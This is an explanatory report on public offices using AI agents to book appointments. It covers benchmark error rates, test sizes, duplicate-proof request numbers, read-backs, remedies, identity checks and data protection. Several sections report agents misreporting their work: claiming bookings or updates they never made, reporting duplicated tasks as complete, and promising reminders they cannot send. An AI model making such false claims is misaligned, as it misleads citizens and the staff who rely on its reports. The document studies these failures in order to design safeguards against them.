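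Two people reviewed 91 failed calls and decided that the agent had made the first serious mistake in 77 of them. The agents often failed at the start because they misheard a name or an email address, even when the caller spelled it out, and could not find the customer's account. In 12 of the calls, the agent's first serious mistake was to make something up. One agent told a customer that it had updated their shipping address, but it had never called the tool for doing so. In a public office, an agent making the same mistake would confirm an appointment that isn't in the calendar.

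Voice agents released later in 2026 still had similar problems. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems in simulated calls about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and deliveries, and in a task guiding a pedestrian through a city. The best system, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded in 49% of single attempts, and it succeeded three times in a row only about half as often. The systems misheard about one in six of the details callers gave to prove their identity, and even the most accurate system misheard 10%.

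These tasks are harder than booking a routine passport appointment. In the five business settings, callers ring only after self-service has refused their request, and the agent has to work out when to look up the rules. Completion rates also vary widely by subject. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 20% of the banking tasks but 67% of the travel tasks. An office therefore can't infer its own error rate from the overall score.

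In the business settings, every system except the weakest made more tool calls than the task needed in 50% to 83% of conversations. The excess was largest in travel, the setting where the right response was most often to do nothing. A booking agent with this tendency might reserve a slot for someone who had only asked about opening hours.

Officials who try out an agent by listening to a few calls may also misjudge it. Bhosale and colleagues found that the systems sounded about equally natural, even though some completed far more tasks than others. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic took turns in conversation reasonably well but completed about 1% of the tasks.

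### Agents that book clinic appointments

Evidence from clinics is closer to the work of a public office. In *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) built an agent on GPT-4o that books, moves and cancels appointments. In tests, it completed 91.8% of 680 artificial scenarios, which included questions about parking and requests for medical advice that it had to refuse. It completed about 90% of the 290 scenarios that tested ordinary bookings, rescheduling and cancellations.

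Hasan and colleagues traced most of the 56 failures to three causes. In 21 scenarios, the patient had conflicting wishes, such as seeing a particular doctor on a day when that doctor had no free slots, and the agent failed to negotiate an alternative in time. In 18, the conversation ran to more than six turns and the agent forgot something the patient had said earlier. Another 11 involved ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday. The rest had rarer causes, including two patients competing for the same slot.

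According to the paper, automatic checks caught every incorrect tool call before it could change the database. Such checks work well for a slot number that does not exist or a date in the wrong format. But both Fridays are real dates, and checking only the tool call cannot show which one the patient meant, so an office should not rely on this kind of check to catch misunderstandings.

The only figures here from live calls come from Hippocratic AI, which sells a telephone agent that speaks to patients on behalf of clinics and insurers. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's audit of thousands of scheduling interactions. In 0.49% of them, the agent told the patient that it had booked an appointment when it had not. The rate fell to 0.13% when a second program checked the clinic's calendar during the call.

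These rates are far lower than the failure rates in simulations, partly because they cover only one kind of error. They exclude, for example, appointments that were made but with the wrong doctor. The paper also gives a broader error rate for booking appointments, 13.7% for the main language model alone and 0.1% for the complete system, but does not explain how these figures relate to the others. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked either set.

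The company's audit of forms is a better model for a public office. Human reviewers rechecked every detail the agent had recorded, such as names and telephone numbers, in a random 2.5% of live calls. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of the details. The share of calls with at least one correction was higher, at 0.58% and 0.44%, because each call contains many details. A booking also depends on several details, and one error is enough to spoil it.

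### What an airline test cannot show about a public office

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined whether existing benchmarks can tell a government if an agent is fit for its work. Drawing on theories of public administration, they set out what a useful benchmark would need:

- tasks that build on one another, as the steps of a real process do
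- realistic tasks and data
- work that public bodies do, or work under the same requirements
- a measure of what the agent costs to run
- a measure of fairness between groups of people.

Researchers used a language model to judge more than 1,300 papers against these criteria. None of the benchmarks met them all. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost, and 1.9% reported fairness. Only eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, climate finance and security.

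A language model can misjudge papers, so the researchers labelled 54 by hand to check its labels. The model and the researchers agreed poorly on whether a benchmark covered a whole process. The model also judged fewer papers relevant to the public sector than the researchers did, so it may have overlooked some. The main finding still holds, because only one paper in the whole collection reported both cost and fairness, and the model and the researchers agreed well on those two criteria. However, the search covered only published research, and governments or suppliers may have unpublished tests.

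Each airline task in τ-bench has one correct outcome, which the researchers could write down in advance. But two experienced officials might disagree about how soon an applicant must be seen for an urgent housing interview. A benchmark could include such cases, but someone would first have to decide which answers are correct, and the office itself may never have done so.

A public office also has duties that an airline doesn't. In their typology of government AI systems, Rystrøm and colleagues list five things that public bodies must uphold: transparency, explainability, non-discrimination, accountability and the capacity to run the system properly. When the airline's agent refuses a request, the benchmark checks that the database is correct and that the customer received certain facts, but not whether the customer could understand and challenge the reason. A customer who gets a bad answer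 from an airline can fly with a competitor, but can't renew their passport through another state.

The average score also doesn't show which customers the agent serves badly. An airline might accept an agent that serves 95% of its customers well and loses the rest. A public office could not accept the same result if the remaining 5% were mostly people who speak the national language poorly.

### An office with 2,000 bookings a day

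If an office took 2,000 bookings a day through an agent and 0.5% of them were wrongful, ten citizens a day would be affected, or about 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. At 0.1%, two a day would be affected.

Most of the ten would probably have a routine appointment and lose a little time. But suppose one booking in 50 is for somebody whose residence permit is about to expire. If errors are equally common in all bookings, about one wrongful booking a week would affect such a person. The share could be higher in practice, because people in complicated situations tend to have longer conversations, which agents lose track of more often.

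Whether ten a day is too many also depends on how many mistakes clerks and web forms make. τ-bench and its voice successors compare AI models with one another, not with people. Hasan and colleagues conclude that their agent is better than human receptionists, but they did not test any receptionists. They took their 85% success rate for humans from a company blog about the price of virtual receptionists, and in their reference they describe it as an "appointment scheduling rate". This may be the share of all calls that end with an appointment, in which case a caller who only wanted directions would count as a failure.

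The false hearing dates in the United States show that officials make serious booking mistakes, but not how often they make them. Mistakes on web forms are even harder to count. A form books whatever the user enters, so when somebody chooses the wrong service, the record looks like a normal booking, and the office may blame the citizen for the wasted visit.

An office can measure its baseline error rate before it introduces an agent by checking a random sample of existing bookings against what people wanted. The sample has to be large for a useful comparison with the agent. If clerks get 1% of bookings wrong and the agent 0.5%, the office would need to check about 4,700 bookings from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only a few hundred from each, it could easily conclude that the worse of the two was better.

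### How many tests an agent needs before launch

If the office wants to be confident that fewer than one booking in 1,000 will be wrongful, it needs to know how many tests the agent must complete without an error.

If the agent completes 3,000 tests without an error, the office can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would have a 99.9% chance of getting each test right, so its chance of getting all 3,000 right would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5%. With a higher error rate, the chance would be even lower. The number of error-free tests needed is about three divided by the error rate limit, which gives 600 tests for a limit of 0.5% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

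Published tests are small by this standard. A perfect score on all 680 of the clinic agent's scenarios would have supported an error rate below about 0.44%, which still allows nearly nine wrongful bookings a day in the imaginary office. A perfect score on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench would support a limit of only about 6%.

An agent that is good enough can also fail the test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a mistake. The office may therefore prefer a larger test that allows for some errors. It would need about 4,750 tests to allow one error, or 6,300 to allow two. It should choose the number of tests beforehand, because testing until the results look good makes a lucky pass more likely.

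All of this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the agent will face. Running 100 scripted conversations 30 times each gives 3,000 results but covers only 100 situations. In DuplexWorld, each system held 765 conversations based on 144 scenarios. Repeating a test shows how consistently the agent behaves, but not how it handles requests that the test writers didn't anticipate.

Real callers also behave differently from simulated ones. Both groups of researchers who tested voice agents used only synthetic English speech, and say that their simulated callers are more patient than real people. People who call a public office may not know what the service is called, may switch languages mid-call or may hand the telephone to a relative. An agent's results from 3,000 conversations with polite, well-organised callers show only how it performs with such callers.

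The office's own requests are the best source of realistic tests. At 2,000 bookings a day, it receives 3,000 requests in a day and a half. It could let the agent propose a booking for each one while clerks continue to make the real ones, and then compare the results. Most of the work would be deciding whether the agent or the clerk was right, which would take 100 hours of staff time for 3,000 cases at two minutes each. Replaying old requests is also not quite enough, because a citizen might have answered the agent's questions differently from the clerk's.

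Rare appointments need their own tests. If 5% of requests concern expiring permits, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 150 of them. Even if the agent handles all 150 correctly, the office can only claim an error rate below about 2% for this group. To claim an error rate below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 tests on expiring permits alone. It therefore makes sense to test the appointments with the most at stake far more than their share of the calendar would suggest.

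The results also apply only to the version the office tested. In DuplexWorld, GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43% of the tasks, while the smaller "mini" model from the same family completed 19%. If a supplier switches to a cheaper or newer model after launch, the office has to run its tests again.

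## Confirmations, failed transactions and repair

A confirmation is reliable only if the message, the record in the booking system and the citizen's choice all match. If the message and the record differ, somebody may travel to an appointment that doesn't exist. An office can largely prevent this with ordinary software. If both show a date the citizen never agreed to, nothing looks wrong until the citizen reads the message carefully. The office needs the citizen's help to prevent this, since nobody else knows what they wanted.

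### Why the language model should not write the confirmation

In tests, agents often report actions they never took. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. In the airline and shop tasks, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of the conversations that failed, or about 10% of all conversations in those two settings. Advani classified the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, so these figures may include conversations in which the agent made the wrong change rather than none.

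In the telephone-company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the agent claimed success in only 3% of failures. Advani warns that one such setting can't prove that the checking caused the low rate. The result is still a good reason to let citizens look up their own appointments, as Serbia's portal does.

The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 679 reports (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented what it had done. Such reports cannot show how common the problem is, because few people write about an agent that worked.

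An agent's false claim can also spread to other records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told a user their flight booking was complete and added both flights to the user's Google Calendar without ever checking that the booking had gone through. A user who doubted the message and checked the calendar would have found the flights there.

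The safer method is to have a separate program write the confirmation. Once the booking system has saved the appointment, this program copies the name, service, place, date and time from the record into a fixed text. The language model can explain what to bring or answer questions about the visit, but the booking details come only from the record. The chat window can show a box with those details only when a record exists. The model might still write "you're booked" by mistake, so the office should tell citizens that only a message with a booking number counts. Whether the office must honour the mistaken sentence is a legal question. How much a message should reveal about the visit is a data protection question.

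The office also has to send a new message whenever the record changes. Otherwise the earlier confirmation can be out of date, which is how some immigrants in the United States nearly missed hearings that the court had moved.

### When the reply never arrives

Suppose a citizen called Ana agrees to slot 412, on Thursday at 9:15.

1. The agent sends the tool call "reserve slot 412 for Ana".
2. The booking system finds the slot free and saves the appointment.
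3. The booking system sends a success message, but the connection breaks and the message never reaches the agent.
4. After 30 seconds without an answer, the agent's software reports a timeout.

The agent now has to decide what to do without knowing whether Ana has an appointment. In *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article from the payment company Stripe, Leach describes three ways such an exchange can fail. The connection may never open, the service may fail partway through the work, or the work may succeed but the reply may be lost. The agent can usually recognise the first failure, but it may not be able to tell the other two apart.

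If the agent tries slot 412 again, the booking system reports that the slot is taken. Ana's own appointment occupies it, but the agent may tell her that someone else booked it first. If she gives up, the slot stays empty on Thursday and the office records her as a no-show. If she accepts 9:30 instead, she has two appointments. She can also get two appointments without any error message if the tool call requests the first free slot instead of a specific one. The first attempt books 9:15, and the second books 9:30, the next free slot.

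Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine AI models as agents on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. None of the services booked appointments, but charging a customer twice is similar to booking an appointment twice. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six most capable models usually checked whether it had gone through before trying again, so they repeated it in only 0.5% of cases. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

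Each task also ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without it, six of the models repeated more actions. Their rate of duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases where a check could have shown what had happened. A citizen asking for a passport appointment is unlikely to include such an instruction.

The most capable models did much worse when the original request was merely slow. In 56% of cases, they checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the first one took effect too. In 90% of all runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so it would probably not tell Ana about her second appointment.

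### Giving each booking a request number

Programmers have long had a remedy, which they call an *idempotency key*. It is a unique number that identifies one intended action, here Ana's booking. The agent's software sends the number with the first request and sends the same number with every repeat. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, an unfinished draft of an internet standard, set out how the receiving service should respond:

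- If the number is new, the service processes the request.
- If it has already completed that request, it returns the earlier result.
- If it is still working on that request, it returns an error saying so.
- If the number arrives with different details, such as another date, it rejects the request.

In Ana's case, the second attempt would return the confirmation she should have received the first time, showing that slot 412 is hers. Google's *CreateBooking Ready* requires businesses that take bookings through Google to return the original booking, not create another, when the same request arrives twice with the same number.

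When Li gave every service this feature, the share of cases with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated slow requests with the original number 432 times, and none of those repeats caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a number or changed the number on the second attempt.

An office shouldn't let the language model manage the number that identifies a booking across repeated attempts, because the model's choice of number can depend on small details of wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid number and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid number in 39 of 40 decisions when the instructions called the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly all 40 times. Ordinary software can create the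 number when the citizen agrees to the appointment and attach it to every attempt.

The number that identifies a request has to reach every program that acts on the booking. If the portal recognises a repeated request but passes it to the police calendar without the number, the calendar may still book twice. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends passing the number along. It also warns against using the time of day as the number, because two users may send requests at the same moment.

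A repeated request returns the original answer even if the booking has changed since. If Ana's appointment has been cancelled, the booking system could still repeat its old success message, so the confirmation program has to read the current record.

A request number also doesn't help if Ana closes the chat and starts again, because the new conversation creates a new number. The booking system therefore needs its own rule for spotting duplicates. Google's *Exemplos e definições de CreateBooking* tells businesses to reject a booking they consider a duplicate of an earlier one, and lets them define a duplicate. A passport office could sensibly define one as a second appointment for the same applicant and service. A rule based on the login alone would stop a parent from booking for two children.

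### Holding the slot and checking the calendar

A temporary hold reserves a slot for a few minutes before the final booking. IHE, which publishes technical standards for healthcare software, describes one in *Hold Appointment [ITI-116]*. The server marks the appointment as "pending" and refuses all other attempts to take the slot until the client books it, cancels the hold or lets the hold expire.

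A hold gives the citizen time to read the details without losing the slot. It also makes a lost reply less harmful at this stage, because at worst the slot stays blocked for a few minutes. The reply to the final booking can still go missing, so that request needs a number too. Holds have to be short, or people who abandon a chat will keep others from booking.

If the agent's software gets no answer, it can also check the booking system for Ana's appointments. This works if the record appears at once, but often it doesn't. Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests* warns that a new booking may not be retrievable immediately, and tells developers to keep trying for 30 minutes before calling for help. Li tested agents that checked the records after a lost reply before repeating the request. They still caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the records appeared with a delay, compared with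 0.8% when they appeared at once.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. Suppose an agent follows a rule that always completes the booking within ten minutes if the first request never arrives. The agent must then send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request does arrive but takes effect only after fifteen minutes, the calendar looks the same for the first ten minutes, so the agent still sends the second request and both bookings go through.

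The proof doesn't apply if the office knows the longest a request can take, because the agent can wait that long before checking. When requests in the simulation took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes produced the right result 99% of the time. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour did so only 84% of the time. An office that runs its own booking system could set such a limit by rejecting any request more than a minute old.

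If the outcome is still unclear, the agent should say it doesn't yet know whether the booking went through and pass the case to staff. Li's results support this. The most capable models usually asked a human operator when they had no way to check an action, and they caused fewer duplicates than when they could check but the records were unreliable. But the simulated operator always knew the right answer. A real office would need someone with calendar access to reply while the citizen is still waiting.

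The last safeguard is to compare all the confirmations sent with all the appointments stored, at least once a day. A simple database query can list:

- confirmations without an appointment
- appointments without a confirmation
- pairs in which a detail differs
- people with two appointments for the same service.

The comparison finds errors even when the programmers didn't foresee their cause. It comes too late for same-day appointments, so an office that offers them should run it every few minutes. It also misses appointments that the agent only announced in the chat, which the office can find only by searching the conversations.

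Asking a second language model to search for false claims works badly. In Advani's tests, the best such model found 13% of them when it could flag a tenth of the conversations for review. A much simpler program that looked for telltale words found 72%, though half of its alarms were false. The office can identify the false alarms by checking every alarm against the calendar.

### Reading the details back to the citizen

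All of these methods would protect a booking for the wrong Friday just as well as one for the right Friday. To find out whether the booking is the one the citizen wants, the agent has to show it to them before it becomes final. This is called a *read-back*. A good one for Ana's daughter might include:

- **Name:** Mila, your daughter, not you
- **Service:** first passport for a child
- **Place:** the police station's full address
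- **Date:** Thursday 14 January, 9:15
- **Documents:** birth certificate and, if the rules require it, both parents' identity cards.

Giving both the weekday and the date makes it easier to notice a mix-up between two Fridays. The list of documents can reveal that the agent has chosen the wrong service, for example if it includes a birth certificate when Ana wanted to renew her own passport.

The portal should take these details from the slot it is holding. If the language model writes them from memory, Ana may approve Thursday while the pending tool call contains Tuesday. Her approval should book exactly the appointment on the screen. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a test conversation in which a simulated customer told the agent to book a flight and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent never booked it. This was partly a flaw in the test,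 but real people also say yes and close the window. A button that makes the booking directly would avoid the problem, because the language model would not have to act after the approval.

A read-back fails when somebody says yes without understanding. They may speak the language poorly, trust the office to know best or want to finish. On the telephone, five details in a row are hard to remember. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tests agents against this behaviour, using simulated users who don't correct an agent's wrong assumption. Because the users are simulated, the results don't show how many citizens would do the same.

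Confirmation questions catch more mistakes when they need more than a yes. Asking "Do you drive a taxi or only a private car?" will uncover a mistake that the applicant would miss if shown only the licence's official name. For a residence permit, the agent should also ask for the expiry date, since an applicant can correctly confirm every detail of an appointment that comes too late. For this reason, an applicant's confirmation can only partly replace an official's approval.

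### Correction periods and reminders

Citizens need some time after booking to change or cancel the appointment without a penalty, because they may notice a conflict with work only when they read the confirmation. This period should start when the confirmation reaches them, so that a late email doesn't shorten it.

Citizens should be able to change the date without first giving up the old slot. If the agent cancels a Thursday appointment and then fails to book one for the following Monday, the citizen has no appointment. The agent should therefore hold the new slot, get the citizen's approval, book it and only then release the old one. The rule against duplicate bookings has to allow for the short time in which both appointments exist.

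A correction period doesn't help citizens who discover a mistake only at the counter, such as an appointment for the wrong kind of licence. It is also of little use for an urgent housing interview booked for the same afternoon.

Reminders give people a second chance to notice a mistake if they arrive early enough for people to act. Serbia's reminder may come too late. An earlier one, perhaps a week ahead, could contain links for "wrong date", "I didn't ask for this" and "I can't come". The office should fill in the reminder from the current record so that it also shows any change since the booking. Someone with two appointments will receive two reminders and can cancel one.

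People whose appointment was never saved will get no reminder, and few will notice that it is missing. If the agent misheard an email address, the confirmation and the reminder will both go to the wrong address. A text message to a number already on file could catch some of these cases.

The agent should also not offer to send a reminder unless it can. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four models without tools on requests they could not carry out. In 37.2% of replies, the model promised to do something it had no means of doing, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have done it already. A citizen who hears "I'll tell you if an earlier date comes up" may stop looking for one.

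### What counts as adequate repair

If a wrongful booking gets past all these checks, the office has to repair it. Cancelling the wrong entry corrects the calendar, but the citizen may have missed a deadline or lost a place in the queue or a day's pay. A repair is adequate if it leaves the citizen no worse off than a correct booking would have.

British ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public bodies, use much the same test. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Guidance on remedies*, updated in March 2025, says the aim is usually to put people back in the position they would have been in without the fault. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Putting things right* asks public bodies to do the same, and to pay appropriate compensation where that isn't possible. The same ombudsman said in a report to Parliament that government organisations have signed up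 to this principle. The principles cover public services in general, so an office has to work out what they mean for an appointment.

| Repair | What the citizen gets back | What may still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and explanation | An acknowledgement that the office was at fault | The appointment, and anything that depended on it |
| Next free slot | An appointment | Weeks of waiting already done |
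| Reserved emergency slot | An appointment close to the original date | A deadline that has passed, wages, travel costs |
| Original application date | Rights that depend on when the person applied | The appointment itself, and hardship in the meantime |

The same ombudsman's *Getting it right* says that an apology and explanation may be enough in many cases. They are probably enough for a duplicate booking that the office finds and cancels the same day, but they are not enough for somebody who took a day off work and found they had no appointment.

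Offering the next free slot is the easiest way for an agent to repair a lost booking, but often a poor one. Suppose a citizen books an appointment in January for 3 March, arrives to find no record of it, and is given the next free slot, on 28 April. Through no fault of their own, they will wait eight weeks longer than people who booked on the same day as they did.

Reserving emergency slots avoids most of this delay. In the imaginary office with 2,000 bookings a day and ten wrongful ones, reserving a slot for every wrongful booking would take up 0.5% of the calendar. The office could release unused slots a day ahead. An office with many branches would need to reserve a few more, because some people can't travel to another city. Some people will prefer a later date that suits their work, and the ombudsman's *Principles for Remedy* tells public bodies to consider the complainant's wishes and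 needs.

If a residence permit has expired, even an appointment the next day may be too late. The office would have to treat the application as made on the original date, if the law allows it. The closest parallel in the guidance is the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's recommendation that councils backdate allowances they should have paid to foster carers. Backdating is less effective for harm that has already happened, such as weeks without benefit or a night on the street.

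To use this remedy, the office must know when the citizen first asked. The booking system can't show this if it never saved an appointment, so the office should store every request, including those that fail, with its time and number. Google's *Request identification* lists auditing among the uses of such numbers. The citizen should receive the number at the start of the booking. The office would then be responsible for finding out what went wrong, and a citizen who has only a chat message wouldn't have to prove it.

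Making up for lost pay and travel costs takes money. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman says the payments it recommends are often modest and largely symbolic, and that it doesn't assess economic losses. It refers people who mainly want compensation to the courts. Few taxi drivers would sue over one day's earnings, so an office that wants to repair such losses should compensate people itself, perhaps with a fixed sum for each wasted visit.

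An agent's error usually affects more than one person. An agent that misreads a rule about children's passports may turn away every parent who asks about them. *Putting things right* says that public bodies should, where appropriate, offer remedies to others who suffered from the same fault. This is easier when the mistake was an agent's rather than a clerk's, because the office can search the agent's stored conversations for the same mistake and write to the people affected, including those who never complained.

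## Identity, permission and personal data

A public office needs very little information to book an appointment, but even a time and an address can put somebody in danger. A stalker could use them to find his victim at the police station. The office therefore has to decide what information the agent collects, who may see or change a booking, and which records the agent can access.

### What a booking needs

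For most bookings, the office needs to know:

- who the appointment is for: a name, and a date of birth or reference number to tell apart people with the same name
- one way to contact them
- which service they need
- where and when they can come.

Some people need an interpreter or a step-free entrance. The interpreter's language can suggest a person's nationality, and needing a step-free entrance can suggest a disability, so the office should keep these details out of its messages.

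The agent doesn't need the case file to book an appointment. The official who decides on a residence permit may have to read about the applicant's income, marriage and health, but none of that affects which appointments are free. The permit's expiry date does matter, but an ordinary program can look it up in the file and give the agent only the last safe day for an appointment.

The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, discussed how this principle applies to AI agents in a January 2026 report. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the ICO advises against processing personal information just because it might be useful someday.

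An insurer asked a doctors' surgery in England to send a terminally ill patient five years of their medical records so that the patient could review them. The surgery instead sent 23 years of records directly to the insurer, and the patient believed that this reduced the payout (Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *GP surgery reprimanded after excessive medical history of terminally ill patient sent*). The ICO blamed a lack of written procedures and regular training. Software that could retrieve only the five years requested would not have sent the other 18, even if staff were poorly trained.

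### What the appointment reveals

The name of a service can reveal as much about a person as their case file. An oncology appointment suggests cancer, an asylum interview reveals immigration status, and an interview about emergency housing for people fleeing violence reveals that the applicant is fleeing violence. The address alone may reveal this information if the building has only one use.

European and British law give extra protection to "special category" data, which include health, ethnic origin and religion. In its *Lindenapotheke* judgment of October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy counts as health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. By the same reasoning, a booking at a cancer clinic probably counts as health data. Immigration status and domestic violence are not on the list, although revealing them can do just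 as much harm. An office that protects only the listed categories would overlook some of the people most at risk.

A message can reveal personal information through its list of recipients. A London police officer emailed people whom a suspect had targeted for compromising information, to tell them that the suspect's bail date had changed. The officer put all the addresses in the "To" field, so the recipients could see who else was involved. This affected 18 people linked to the UK Parliament. The email's context was sensitive even though its content was not, according to Professional Security's *Met reprimanded over data protection*.

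A booking confirmation can also reveal a sensitive appointment to anyone who sees it on a shared family phone or a locked screen, or to a stranger if the citizen has given up the number. For such appointments, the text message could read, "You have an appointment on Thursday 14 January at 9:15. Log in for details." The sender's name has to be neutral too, because a name like "Cancer Centre" reveals the kind of appointment before anyone opens the message.

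Appointment messages should leave out the service and the address by default, for every appointment at the office. If only domestic violence cases received vague messages, a violent partner would soon learn what a vague message means. Leaving out these details makes mistakes harder to spot, because the citizen can't check them at a glance. The agent can therefore ask while booking, "Is this number private, and may we name the service in messages?"

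### A former partner on the telephone

Suppose Jelena has left a violent partner and has an appointment to replace her passport. He rings the office, gives her name and date of birth, and asks the agent when her appointment is. If the agent accepts those two details as proof of identity, he learns when and where to find her. He can also cancel the appointment to stop her travelling, or replace her telephone number with his and receive later messages meant for her.

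He may learn something even if the agent refuses to discuss Jelena's appointments. A reply such as "I can't give you details of that booking" confirms that a booking exists. He may also find out by trying to book a passport appointment in her name, because a booking system that blocks duplicates may reply that she already has one. The agent should give unverified callers the same answer whether or not there is an appointment. It should send information about an existing booking only to Jelena, through a channel she has confirmed.

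Security questions are meant to stop strangers, so adding more would do little to stop a former partner, who may know a woman's old address, her mother's maiden name and her identity card number. A code sent to her phone is better, unless he has kept the phone or can read her messages on a shared tablet. People at risk from a former partner need the option of a stronger check, or of allowing changes only through trained staff. The agent needs to see only "extra check required" on the record, not the reason.

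Authentication alone would not be enough. Even if he used his own name and passed every check, he would not be authorised to see Jelena's appointment. A partner's authorisation can change on the day the couple separates.

British police forces have made disclosures of this kind. In March 2024, Staffordshire Police served an alleged abuser with a protection notice that contained the victim's current address, according to the ICO's *Action taken against Staffordshire Police after victim's address wrongly disclosed*. He had not known the address, and she had already moved several times to escape him. In London, an officer gave a defendant unredacted papers containing a stalking victim's new address and telephone number, and he contacted her on that number. Both were staff mistakes, and neither involved a caller getting past an identity check. The cases show how serious such a disclosure can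 be, but not how often a booking agent would make one.

After the Staffordshire case, the ICO advised organisations to check templates for addresses they don't need and to confirm regularly that contact details are still correct. A booking agent can do both more consistently than busy staff, but if its template contained an unneeded address, it would disclose that address in every message.

On the telephone, a strict identity check also rejects genuine callers when the voice agent mishears their details. Bhosale and colleagues measured an error rate of about one misheard identity detail in six. At that rate, an agent that checks three details will mishear at least one in 42% of calls, if the errors are independent. With the most accurate system they tested, this would happen in 27% of calls. Accepting near matches would let more genuine callers through, but it would also help impostors. It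 would be safer to have the caller approve the request in an app or type in a code.

### How much proof each action needs

The table lists the suggested level of proof of identity for each action, based on what an impostor could do through that action. A *strong login* means an app or an electronic certificate rather than a password alone.

| Action | What an impostor could do | Proof for a routine appointment | Proof for a sensitive appointment |
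|---|---|---|---|
| See free slots | Nothing to a particular person | None | None |
| Book | Take a slot in somebody's name, or discover that they already have one | Login, or a code sent to the contact address and an identity check at the counter | Strong login or trained staff |
| View | Learn where somebody will be | Login | Strong login |
| Change the time | Make somebody miss a deadline | Login, with a notice to the contact on file | Strong login and a new approval |
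| Cancel | Take away the appointment | Login or a private link in the confirmation, with a notice | Strong login, with a short period to restore the slot |
| Change contact details | Receive every later message | Strong login, with notices to the old and new contacts | Strong login or trained staff, and the citizen chooses where the notice goes |

Cancelling a routine appointment requires less proof of identity than viewing one because offices want people to give up slots they won't use. A private link lets someone cancel in seconds without showing the booking details. If a stranger uses the link to cancel, the cancellation notice alerts the citizen. The notice may come too late for someone whose permit expires in four days, so the booking system should hold the cancelled slot for a while so they can reclaim it.

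When the phone number on an account changes, a notice sent to the old number normally exposes a hijacking. But if the account holder has just escaped from a man who has the old phone, the notice would warn him, so the account holder should choose where it goes.

The Serbian portal already passes the reliability of each login to its assistant, so it could require a strong login for certain actions. Identity checks make bulk booking harder, but requiring a login for everything could exclude people whose papers have all expired. They could book with a code and prove their identity at the counter, where somebody has to check it anyway.

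### Booking for somebody else

Many of the people who most need help with a government office rely on someone else to book for them, such as a daughter, a care worker, or a neighbour who helps because they can't read the office's letter. If the office has no simple way to authorise these helpers, people will share passwords, and the office won't be able to tell whether the person or their helper is making the booking.

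A permission should record who may act, for whom, for which services and actions, and until when. Permission to book should be separate from permission to view, so that a neighbour can arrange a pension appointment without seeing the hospital appointments of the person they are helping. The citizen should also be notified of everything a helper does, if possible on a device the helper doesn't control. Some citizens will want to grant permission at the counter, because a form that requires two strong logins is useless to somebody who needs help with computers.

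Permission is harder to check when the appointment is for a child. A population register may show that a man is the father, but not that a court has barred him from contact. If he can view his daughter's passport appointment, he knows when and where her mother will be. The office should let one parent hide an appointment from the other while staff check the court order.

Serbia's service lets citizens book for up to four relatives. A wife may be happy for her husband to book for both of them this year but not next year. Permission therefore needs an end date or a way to withdraw it without immediately telling the other person.

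If a citizen uses a private company's AI agent as a helper and gives it their portal password, the agent can use every service on the portal. It is safer to give the agent a digital pass that allows only one action, such as booking one passport appointment before 1 March. The portal can then ask the citizen directly to approve the final details, because the office has no other way of knowing what the citizen told the agent.

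*Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), written on behalf of the ICO and Britain's competition regulator, similarly advises users to start with limited access and check whether a permission covers one task or is ongoing. Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, gives a restaurant reservation as an example of a low-risk task. Booking a government appointment involves much the same software but is more likely to reveal that somebody is ill or seeking asylum.

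According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO said in October 2026 that a user's instruction to an agent does not provide a lawful basis for all the processing that may follow. The ICO also wants organisations to have a clear way to identify when an agent is operating, and suggests registering each agent to an owner with a set purpose and permissions. Both measures would help a public office manage its own agent and any private agents it allows.

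### Which records the agent can reach

An office can give the agent an account with access to everyone's appointments and tell the model to show each caller only their own, or it can give the agent only the permissions of the citizen who has logged in.

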